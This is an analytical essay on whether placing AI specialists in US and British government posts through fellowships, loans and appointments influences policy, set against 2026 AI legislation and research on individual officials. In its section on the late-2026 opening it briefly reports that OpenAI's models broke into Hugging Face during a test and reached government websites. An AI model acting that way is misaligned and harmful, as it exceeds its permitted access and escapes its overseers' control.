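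The Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, the law on Soviet warheads, is only a partial example of successful preparation, because foundations supplied evidence and an expert but not the original idea. The act followed a foundation-funded report that Nunn later said had an "astounding effect", and Carnegie's president arranged for Ash Carter to brief the two senators. But by Carter's own account, which Open Philanthropy quotes in a footnote, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme before he helped them draft the bill.

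Earlier that autumn, Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had proposed spending $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union, but they withdrew the proposal when colleagues objected. The Nunn-Lugar version passed the Senate by 86 votes to 8. Nunn held the same seat both times, so his position can't explain the difference. The report, the narrower focus on weapons, Lugar's support and the worsening news from Moscow probably all helped. Carter was a Harvard professor at the time, so this is better evidence for funding experts whom senators will meet than for placing people in government.

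In April 2008, Treasury officials wrote an internal plan, nicknamed "Break the Glass", for buying bad mortgage assets from banks. Having this plan helped the Treasury respond quickly. In September, when the crisis was at its worst, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill asking for $700 billion with almost no oversight. Congress rewrote the bill with much more oversight, the House voted it down, and a longer version passed on October 3. gabsherm conflates the plan with the bill, crediting the bank rescue to a three-page proposal that the Treasury drafted months before the crisis.

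Eleven days later, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson announced that he would use up to $250 billion of the money to buy bank shares. He could do so because the law broadly defined the assets Treasury could buy, and his staff had already considered the option in April. The prepared plan helped get a rescue through Congress quickly, but officials already in office decided how to spend the money.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to propose a strategy against cyberattacks, included four sitting members of Congress who could act on its recommendations. It published more than 80 of them in March 2020. Nine months later, the public learned that hackers had entered US government networks through software made by SolarWinds. In 2022, Congress drew heavily on the commission's work when it required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. By gabsherm's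 estimate, the government implemented roughly 80% of the recommendations over five years.

The SolarWinds hack explains less of this than the timing suggests. Both chambers had passed a defence bill containing about two dozen of the recommendations just before the hack became public. The reporting law took another 15 months. Its supporters failed to get it into the next defence bill and got it passed only a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The commissioners in Congress, some of whom sat on the committees that write the defence bill, could try again every year, while an outside group would have needed someone to give it access each time.

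The PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Much of it came from older proposals that had previously lacked enough political support, and Justice Department officials sent Congress a draft just over a week after the attacks. Legislators then changed the draft, and Dick Armey, the Republican leader in the House, pushed for expiry dates on many of the new powers.

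A crisis helps whoever has policy text ready, whether or not the text is good. Industry will have text ready too, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists as part of industry's head start.

In these cases, having a text ready mostly saved time, while people in office decided whether to use it and what to change. This is a good reason to want capable people in government, but a weaker reason to fund placement programmes, because Nunn, Paulson and the commissioners from Congress were far more senior than a typical fellow, and no outside programme put them in their posts.

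### Prepared efforts that failed

All four cases are well known because a law passed. An estimate of the value of preparation must also include the prepared efforts that failed.

After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a new ban on assault weapons within six weeks. She had written the 1994 ban and had served in the Senate for two decades. The president supported her, and much of the public was horrified. In April 2013 the Senate rejected her ban 60 to 40. A milder proposal on background checks won 54 votes but needed 60. The long-prepared campaign for a cap-and-trade climate law also failed in the Senate.

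A crisis can also end the chance to pass a policy. The September 11 attacks led Congress to pass existing surveillance proposals, but ended serious work on the Patients' Bill of Rights, whose supporters had prepared for years.

Preparation still helps when politicians want to act. But the gun and climate campaigns lacked votes, and staff-level specialists can do little to win those. A donor who judged the odds from the four successes would be far too optimistic. Baumgartner's finding that policy stayed the same on about 60% of lobbied issues is probably a better starting point, although most of those issues didn't involve a sudden crisis.

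### How many people are still there when the window opens

People placed early may leave before they are needed. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that a programme places 20 people and that each has an independent 5% chance of sitting in the office that ends up making the decision. If the window opens immediately, the chance that at least one of them is there is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

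Now suppose that the window opens three years later and that 85% of those still in government stay each year. On average about 12 remain (20 × 0.85^3 = 12.3), and the chance falls:

1 − 0.95^12.3 = 47%

The programme could keep the number at 20 by placing three more people each year, though some of the 20 would always be new. Those who leave can still be of some use, since a former official at a think tank may know whom to call.

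A bigger weakness is the assumption of independence. A new president replaces political appointees across the government at about the same time and can close or redirect whole offices. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, everyone working under it faced the same change at once. According to gabsherm, a federal board that reviewed cyberattacks was dissolved during an investigation.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 50% chance that a new administration shuts all 12 or so people out of the decision. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance of being in the right office. Each person's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of having at least one there is now:

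0.5 × (1 − 0.9^12.3) = 36%

Doubling the number of people raises this chance only to 46%, and no number can raise it above 50%. It works better to split the same 12 people so that half can be useful only under the current administration and half only under a new one. The chance then returns to about 48% whoever wins. A funder would gain more from placing people with both parties, or in career posts that survive a change of president, than from placing more people of the same kind.

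Congress can change just as abruptly. In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In January they will chair every committee and, by the usual practice, fill most of the committee staff positions. A fellow who spent two years working for a Republican chairman will then have less influence, however good their work was.

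Funders could reduce attrition by placing people later. In the first illustration, about 61% of people remain after three years. Three years in government would therefore have to multiply a person's chance of being in the right office by about 1.6 for early placement to do as well as placing 20 people just as the window opens.

That seems achievable for posts that need a security clearance or the trust of a committee chairman, because a newcomer may have almost no chance of getting one in time. It's less likely for a technical job at an agency that suddenly needs AI specialists and will hire whoever can do the work. And a funder can choose to place people late only if it knows roughly when the window will open, which these funders say they don't know.

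### The opening in late 2026

A policy window appeared to open in September 2026. Over the summer, companies had disclosed a series of security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. Ten members of the House wrote in a letter that OpenAI hadn't noticed for about a week (quoted in FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also reached US and Australian government websites. On September 25, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

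Congress had plenty of proposed AI legislation. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, kept the Obernolte-Trahan draft's audits and would also require incident reports (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senators were negotiating a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), their draft would have let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws.

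None of it passed before the election. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and the House left a day early for a recess that lasted through the midterms. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" that companies would control. He said anything broader "would be impossible" before the election and probably until the new Congress (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. By September 29, the main Senate talks, between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had stalled too (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

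Preparation failed in this recent case, but not for lack of expertise. Don Beyer, Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu, who are among the House members most involved in AI policy, all signed the letter. They had a visible problem and draft laws but didn't control the House's calendar.

The White House moved faster. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Nvidia) signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee them, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Days later Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force that would carry out the accord. The force has no authority from Congress (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

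At its first meeting, in October, the Force commissioned a report on the risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and human control of AI models. It also told one of its leaders, Emil Michael, to set up a way to report incidents. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The Force's chairman, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry create its own safety standards body (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). A specialist who helped write those standards could have a large influence without new legislation, although the next president could abandon the arrangement.

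In early December members of Congress published three stronger bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly as follows:

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a draft by Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
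| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A licence for advanced models before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because CAISI could use it to forbid fully automated AI research. They think its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If it passed in mid-2027, those measures would take effect around the end of 2028.

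The three bills would also move the important decisions again. A technical specialist who wanted to influence federal testing would probably have chosen the AI Safety Institute in 2024. After Trump's June 2026 order, the NSA looked better, and by October the Super Intelligence Force also looked better. Under the SAFE AI Act, the best choice would be CAISI, the renamed institute. A person can change offices as the decisions move, if the new offices will hire them, but a funder who had put everyone in one office would have been wrong more than once in about two years.

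None of the December bills is likely to become law in its present form. This Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the new Senate they'll need at least four Republican votes to reach 60. All three bills leave stronger state laws in place, a big change from the preemption in the June draft and the September negotiations, but Republicans could demand preemption again in exchange for their votes.

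It is also unclear which committees will do the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader, hasn't said whether he supports a joint House-Senate committee (Lau and colleagues). Until Jeffries and Schumer decide, a placement programme can't know which committee staff would have most influence over a bill.

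The rules on who may test models are also undecided. ethanelasky reports that, according to people involved in drafting, licensed verification organisations might have to be for-profit companies, wait before hiring former employees of the leading AI developers, or refuse money from funders with ties to those developers. The last condition could exclude any organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, because its funder Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo could lose this work to commercial firms with less experience of dangerous models.

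These accounts come from private conversations at an event whose rules prevented him from naming the speakers, and he had no drafts he could share. He opposes the conditions, although there is a reasonable case for keeping evaluators financially independent of the companies they test. Congressional staff often write this kind of provision themselves, and he says many of them want to know more about AI but don't know whom to trust. He thinks a constituent with relevant experience could write a short memo and meet one of them with several hours' work.

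## How outside programmes put people into government posts

Congressional staff who want to know more about AI but don't know whom to trust can take on a specialist for a year, with an outside programme paying the salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, runs such a fellowship for people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. It also sends fellows to federal agencies and think tanks.

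### One applicant's route through Horizon

An engineer with five years' experience at an AI company might want to work for a Senate committee. To join Horizon's 2027 class, she had to apply by August 30, 2026, according to the call reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). She needed to know her subject but didn't need policy experience. Horizon assessed applicants through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test, and planned to make most of its offers by the end of November.

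The Horizon Institute for Public Service accepted fewer than 3.5% of applicants to its previous class. It received "well over 1,000" applications, according to its job advert *Program Director (Talent)*, and took 35 people, its largest class so far, according to another advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026).

If she got in, she will train part-time from January to March while keeping her current job. The course covers how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and it ends with a weekend in Washington. In April and May she will look for an office to host her. She will choose which offices to approach, and Horizon will introduce her to them, comment on her applications and help her prepare for interviews. She will probably start work in the summer, nine to twelve months after the application deadline.

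Since the August deadline, the White House has set up its Super Intelligence Force and Democrats have won both houses of Congress. But she doesn't have to choose an office until April, when she will know who chairs each committee, so she can take some of these changes into account.

Horizon's fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). His examples included technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. Neither Horizon nor the donor chooses the topics, so a donor who is mainly worried about an AI catastrophe will pay for some work that has little to do with it.

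Horizon will pay the engineer $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years' experience, earn a base salary of $78,000 and can work only at think tanks, for six months. Senior fellows, a new level for people with about twelve years' experience or more, start at $190,000.

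The standard salary for fellows was $105,000 in 2023. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon didn't want low pay to put people off, but also didn't want to attract anyone who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the first class. Horizon says it turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes, but critics still see a conflict of interest in who pays the fellows.

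### What fellows may do, and where they go

In Congress, fellows often do the same jobs as regular staff. TechCongress (2026), which places technologists there, tells applicants that they will report to a senior staff member, such as a legislative director, and have duties similar to their colleagues'.

The limits come mainly from the host institution's ethics rules. House offices may not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsoring organisation, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the Senate, an outsider who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, and the supervisor must report who is paying them. In executive agencies, a criminal conflict-of-interest law bars officials, including those on loan from another employer, from working on matters that would affect their own finances or that employer's.

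After the first year, the engineer may be able to stay for a second, possibly with a different host. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government, including at the State Department and the Department of War. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine of its fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

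### Larger and faster fellowships

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a fellowship programme since 1973. Its 2024–25 class had 281 fellows, according to AAAS's *Program History*, about eight times as many as Horizon's largest class. Fellows come from all the sciences and serve for a year. Sponsors have included AAAS itself, the Moore Foundation and professional societies, according to ASU News' *7 ASU graduate alumni earn placements in prestigious science policy program* (2021).

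Government agencies can also pay for AAAS fellows. From 2018 to 2022, AAAS ran fellowships at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) under a contract with the agency. This makes the programme cheaper for donors but more dependent on the administration in power. When the Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, a fellow on such a contract would have lost both the office and the funding, whereas Horizon would still pay its engineer if she lost her host. That year's changes reached well beyond USAID, and Rashada Alexander, who directs the AAAS programme, wrote in a post circulated by AAAS (2025) that they were affecting current fellows, incoming fellows and alumni.

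TechCongress works only with Congress and had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). It takes no money from companies, and it says no single funder provides more than 20% of its budget. It also avoids candidates with a narrow policy agenda. It is therefore less suitable than Horizon for a donor who wants specialists in catastrophic AI risk, although its independence may make offices more willing to trust it.

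None of these programmes can respond quickly to a crisis. Horizon tried to fix that in summer 2026 with the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which recruits people to work on AI security in the executive branch. Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026) gives a deadline of July 22 and says placements would begin "as soon as possible". The posts last one year, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026).

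The programme saves time by choosing people who need little preparation. Applicants must be US citizens with relevant experience, and Horizon prefers those who have held a security clearance, since a new one can take many months. This makes it more practical to place people after a policy window has opened. But the programme costs more, because ordinary fellows earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more and senior ones start at $250,000, well above the top of the normal federal pay scale. By Zwetsloot's 2023 reasoning, such salaries will attract some people who won't stay in government. That matters less for a programme meant to fill urgent gaps than for one meant to start careers.

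### Training that stops short of a post

Some fellowships don't include a government post. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, ran one in Washington from June to August 2026. According to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), each fellow carried out a research project under an expert supervisor. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has AI-safety fellows who develop detailed policy proposals. Its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports 3,700 applicants for the latest class, so many people want to do this work.

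Horizon has cheaper programmes too. Its part-time, remote Career Accelerator offers mentoring, training and grants of up to $100,000 per person. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) recommends it to mid-career professionals who need 3 to 12 months of support while they change fields, among others. Horizon also holds workshops in Washington. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026), people who attended one in 2025 now work at or have ties to CAISI, the White House science office and several think tanks.

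Participants in these programmes have to find a post themselves. The programmes may still suit someone who has a good chance of getting an ordinary government job and mainly lacks contacts or a published proposal. They are less useful to an office that has no money to hire anyone.

### Loans from other employers

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and certain non-profits. A loan can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it to four. The agency and the employer negotiate who pays, and the employer may pay everything. Staff must normally have worked for the employer for at least 90 days before being lent, so a donor can't fund a new job at a university and have the new hire lent out immediately.

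Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, joined the US AI Safety Institute on loan in April 2024, when it had a handful of staff. Congress had never given the institute its own budget, and it ran on what he called "couch change" from the Commerce Department. In a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), he suggested that costing the government nothing was one of his chief qualifications. He was on sabbatical, and a Stanford public-service programme helped make his leave possible, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024).

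The loan made Reich a senior adviser in the institute's leadership, a position few fellows could expect, and he was responsible for its work with civil-society groups. He chose to leave on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration. He had seriously considered staying, but the institute's future was uncertain and he wanted to finish other projects before returning to teach in September. Loans suit people with established careers elsewhere, but those careers also give them a reason to leave.

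### Political appointments and ordinary jobs

A US president makes about 4,000 political appointments, roughly 1,300 of which need Senate approval. Appointees can have far more authority than fellows. Reich gives the example of Ben Buchanan, who went from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, to the White House and became a chief architect of Biden's AI order. Biden's appointees lost their jobs when Trump took office, and Trump revoked the order the same day.

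Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the think tank where Buchanan built his expertise, but it couldn't make a president appoint him. At most, donors can support people in both parties whom a future administration might want.

A career post in the civil service is safer because a permanent official normally keeps the job when the president changes, but federal hiring takes about three months on average, and often longer if the job requires a clearance. Some government programmes hire technologists directly. The US Digital Corps, which offers two-year paid posts to people early in their careers, had hired more than 150 people for 25 agencies by 2024, according to *On USDC’s third anniversary, Fellows from all three cohorts reflect* (2024). The programme began under Biden and has continued under Trump, and its director, Chris Kuang (2026), congratulated another graduating class this year.

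New recruits have less protection. In March 2025, Reich worried that blanket dismissals of probationary employees might accidentally gut the AI Safety Institute, although as far as he knew this hadn't happened. Trump had also ordered a new category for career posts that influence policy, which would make the people in them easier to dismiss. A donor therefore can't assume that the career posts that matter most here are permanent.

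Experienced specialists may not stay in government long. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) followed 27 people who had led federal agencies' work on AI and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers.

### Recruitment from outside the British civil service

Britain relies much less on political appointments. Each minister may have a few special advisers, who leave when the minister or the government does, but there are only a little over a hundred in total. By law, departments must otherwise recruit civil servants on merit through fair and open competition. Exceptions allow them to bring in outsiders more quickly for temporary jobs or on secondment from another employer, usually for up to two years.

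The government used its freedom to recruit outsiders when it set up the body that became the AI Security Institute. In June 2023 it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair what was then a taskforce, which hired researchers from leading AI companies and universities. The institute continued after Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. Most of its staff held civil-service jobs, so their employment didn't end with the change of government, as a special adviser's would have.

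The routes compare roughly as follows.

| Route | Speed | Authority | Length of service | If the government changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | 9 to 12 months from the deadline | Usually junior or mid-level staff | 6 to 12 months, with a possible second term | The fellow keeps the salary, but the host may lose influence |
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship | As soon as an agency can take the person | Staff or senior adviser | 1 year | New leaders may end or redirect the work |
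| IPA loan | As soon as the agency and employer agree, plus any clearance | Can be senior from the first day | Up to 2 years, or 4 with an extension | Either side may end the loan |
| US political appointment | Days or weeks, but months if the Senate must approve | Highest | Rarely longer than the president's term | The job normally ends |
| US career post | About 3 months on average | Low at first for most recruits | Indefinite after probation | The job usually survives, with new priorities |
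| British civil service | Months for an open competition, less for a temporary post | Varies with the post | Up to 2 years for most exceptions, otherwise indefinite | Officials stay, special advisers leave |

The quickest ways to get real authority in government give it for the shortest time. If an important decision is a few months away, a donor would do better to help an agency borrow a senior expert than to fund a group of beginners. If the decision might come at any time in the next decade, career posts look better, and a one-year fellowship is mainly useful as a way into them.

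### What the programmes' figures can show

Horizon reports that it finds a host for nearly all its fellows. This shows little more than that offices want free specialists, since Horizon chooses each fellow over about thirty other applicants and the host pays nothing.

The retention figures depend heavily on what each programme counts. TechCongress says that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, but only 35 of its 130 fellows (27%) had become full-time congressional staff by the end of 2025. Horizon's figure of over 90% combines government with other policy work, so an alumna at a think tank would count. That may be fair, since Horizon also places fellows in think tanks, but a donor who wants to fund people inside government needs a separate figure for government jobs.

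The 27% is the most informative of these figures, even though it is the lowest, because a congressional office that hires its former fellow has to start paying for someone it used to have for free. Its willingness to pay is better evidence that the fellow was useful than a supervisor's praise.

TechCongress commissioned an outside evaluation of its first three classes, and the Ford Foundation paid for it. The evaluator, Shorr, explains in *Our first three years* that his main question, for both fellows and supervisors, was what enables fellows to contribute to their offices' work. He judged the programme a clear success, but he wasn't trying to probe for weaknesses as a typical evaluation would, and he covered operational problems in a separate confidential report. FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress* summarised the main message as lawmakers still needing to see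 technical expertise as a necessity instead of a luxury. The evaluation is useful to someone running a fellowship but doesn't measure what Congress would have done without the fellows.

AAAS reports that 88% of its alumni gained lasting professional connections and 76% continued to advocate for specific policies. Neither figure measures how many work in government. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, interviewed several fellows for its review, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. They all said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, though Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence.

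People who win a competitive fellowship might have reached government anyway. The best evidence on this comes from *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* by The People Lab, a Harvard research group that studies public servants. The group used data on more than 2,000 applicants to four US public-service fellowships to compare fellows with finalists who had missed out. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job in the year after the fellowship, and were still significantly more likely to have one up to eight years after starting it.

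The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares how fellows' and finalists' employment changed over time, so a constant gap between the two groups doesn't distort the result. The method can't fully rule out that selectors picked people who were already about to move into government. But the finalists were similarly motivated, and 30 points is a large effect, so selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

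The effect could be larger or smaller for AI specialists. Founders Pledge reports that fewer than 1% of people with new AI doctorates enter government, so most fellows with that background would probably have gone elsewhere. On the other hand, AI companies can offer them much more money to leave. If the 30-point effect did apply to Horizon, a class of 35 would put about ten extra people in government in the following year. At $153,000 for an ordinary fellow's salary, stipends and move, the cost would be:

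$153,000 ÷ 0.3 = $510,000 for each additional person

This leaves out Horizon's staff and training, but it also doesn't count the benefit of the year of work each fellow has already done.

On the same assumptions, the Career Accelerator would add as many people to government per dollar as the fellowship if it changed the careers of just over 1% of its participants. Horizon committed about $400,000 in grants to the first 60 or so participants, or about $6,700 each, so it could support about 23 of them for the price of one fellow. A funder who only wants more people in government should therefore find out what happens to the Accelerator's participants before paying for a bigger fellowship.

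## Whether individual officials change what governments do

Spending about $510,000 to bring an extra specialist into government makes sense only if that person changes what the government does. New officials inherit their office's rules, budget and boss, and someone else in the job might make the same choices. Economists and political scientists have measured how much individual officials matter, mostly in repeated work such as buying supplies or drafting bills.

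### Separating the person from the office

If one hospital pays less for medicines than another, its buyer may be good at the job, or the hospital may be closer to the supplier. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by following buyers who move from one office to another.

Suppose congressional office A introduces 20 bills a quarter and office B introduces 12. An aide moves from A to B, after which A introduces 18 and B introduces 14. The aide seems to add two bills a quarter. Without her, A would originally have introduced 18 bills to B's 12, a gap of six instead of eight, so she accounted for a quarter of the original gap. If neither office's output had changed after her move, the whole gap would be due to the offices themselves.

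With thousands of moves, researchers can estimate a value for every person and every office at once:

result = value of the people + value of the office + effect of the date + chance

The estimates will be wrong if people tend to move just as an office is about to change anyway. An energetic new director might hire better staff and also simplify the paperwork, and the staff would get credit for the effects of both. Researchers check whether results were already improving before the move. They also check whether replacing a weak official with a strong one improves results about as much as the reverse worsens them. If people mostly moved to offices that suited them, the gains would be bigger than the losses.

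*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) used this method on 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. The average procurement officer worked with about five organisations, such as schools, hospitals and ministries, so there were many switches to study. The researchers used the text of the contracts to compare prices for the same goods. When an organisation switched from an officer in the worst quarter of officers to one in the best, its prices fell by 18% on average. Prices hadn't been falling beforehand, and switches in the other direction raised them by a similar amount.

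The study's best-known result is that officers and organisations together explain 39% of the variation in prices, with roughly half due to each. That number is easy to misread because it compares standard deviations. The combined effects had a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with 1.28 for prices (in logarithms, after allowing for the type of good and the month). Researchers more often compare variances, which are the squares of those numbers:

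(0.49 ÷ 1.28)² = 15%

On that basis, individual officers explain only about 4%. The 18% drop is more useful to a donor, but few placements will replace one of the worst officials with one of the best.

The better officers had usually run more auctions and specialised in fewer products, and they attracted more bidders. One officer buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov disqualified a supplier for leaving out the height of the sole and heel. Only two firms ended up bidding, and the orphanage paid almost the maximum price. Officers who paid less also tended to have fewer delays and disputes, so their lower prices didn't come just from using unreliable suppliers.

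Best and colleagues also studied a policy that favoured Russian goods. If a supplier of foreign goods won an auction in which someone had offered Russian ones, the government paid only 85% of the winning bid. They estimate that the policy cut prices by 12% under the least effective quarter of officials, but by only 0.7% under the most effective quarter. Under some of the best officials, prices rose. The policy attracted more local bidders to badly run auctions, while well-run auctions already had enough competition.

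Whether an AI testing rule helps or harms may likewise depend on the agency that runs it.

Russia is unusual in having no central civil service that recruits and trains procurement officers, so their abilities may vary more than those of American officials. Regional measures of corruption barely predicted which officers paid high prices, which makes corruption a less likely explanation for the price differences.

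### People who run offices

Managers can affect the work of a whole office. In *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, Fenizia (2022) studied Italy's social security agency, which rotates managers between offices that process claims for pensions, unemployment insurance, disability and other benefits. Fenizia measured productivity from 2011 to 2017 as the number of claims, weighted by complexity, that an office processed per full-time worker.

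A manager one standard deviation better than average (better than about 84% of the others, if managerial talent follows a bell curve) raised an office's productivity by 10%. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring when a more productive manager took over. A fellow has no comparable power over who works in an office, so the 10% is weak evidence of what a fellow could achieve.

*Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, 2025) found that deaths in Chile's public hospitals fell by 8% after the government introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for hospital chief executives, and that a change in the mix of patients doesn't explain the fall. The improvement came from hospitals that recruited better chief executives, many of whom had studied management and replaced doctors with no management training.

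Those doctors presumably knew more about medicine than their replacements did. Similarly, a leading machine-learning researcher could be a poor choice to run an AI testing agency, even if the agency badly needs such researchers on its staff.

Good managers are also hard to keep. *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025) studies Italy's 2014 cap on top public salaries. Affected managers became 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, and the most productive were especially likely to go. More of their colleagues then left too. The researchers estimate that the cap reduced the productivity of public management by about 2% but cut public employment costs by only 0.1%.

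AI specialists can gain far more by leaving than most Italian managers could, so Horizon's high rapid-response salaries are easier to defend. But those salaries last only a year, and a fellow who then takes an ordinary government job may face a large pay cut.

### Working for a president from the other party

Someone who stays in government for ten years will probably serve under a president they voted against. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) studied what happens then by matching US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations.

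The share of political appointees who were Democrats was 49 percentage points higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. Among career officials, the share did not change with the president's party, and belonging to that party didn't help them advance.

The researchers measured performance using about 1.1 million contracts for services and works. They compared each procurement officer's contracts when her party held the White House and when it didn't. The average contract cost 18.6% more than planned. When the other party held the White House, overruns were higher by about 1% of the contract's original value, or about 6% of the average overrun.

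Most of the effect was in contracts worth at least $25,000, which tend to be more complex and leave more to the officer's judgement. Misaligned officers also had longer delays on contracts with longer planned durations. The results were similar for the change from Bush to Obama and the change from Obama to Trump, so neither party's officials were unusually prone to the effect. In surveys, officials reported working harder and identifying more with their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House. The researchers think lower morale is the most likely explanation, since misaligned officers didn't receive harder contracts.

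This is fairly good news for placing people in career posts, because they can usually keep their jobs under an unsympathetic president and do them nearly as well. But the officers in this study were buying things the new administration still wanted. If the president cancels an AI specialist's programme, that limits the specialist's work much more than low morale would.

The data also leave out staff in some sensitive departments, including Defense, which contains the NSA. The data end before Trump's second term, when he moved to weaken job protection in career posts that influence policy. Career jobs were probably more secure in the period Spenkuch and colleagues studied than they would be for a new fellow today.

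### Aides who write the bills

The work of congressional staff is closer to what most AI fellows do. Aides usually draft bills, but Congress doesn't record which aide wrote which one. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, addressed this problem by extending the method of following movers to whole teams. Their House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 covered about 15,000 personal staff, roughly 2,800 of whom changed offices.

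The researchers estimate that staff explain about 40% of the difference between offices that produce more bills than the median and those that produce fewer (37% to 49%, depending on the method). Staff also explain about 40% of the difference in bills that become law. In their simplest analysis, the share fell to 20% to 25% for getting a bill out of committee or through a House vote, where committee staff and party leaders do more of the work.

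The 40% is the combined share of a team, which in the main analysis includes about five movers per office at any time. When Kao and Ji added the staff who never moved, the average team grew to 13 people and the staff share to roughly 65%. If everyone contributed equally, one person would account for 5% to 8% of the difference between offices, but contributions were very unequal. The median aide added almost no bills, partly because many aides answer letters or deal with the press, while a handful contributed as much as a typical Representative. The choice of person and job therefore matters more than the number of people a programme places.

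An aide's effect appeared in the quarter they arrived and disappeared in the quarter they left. A fellow can evidently be useful within months, but the benefit may end with the fellowship. The study could detect subtler effects, such as a fellow teaching a colleague how to judge a safety test, only if they changed the number of bills.

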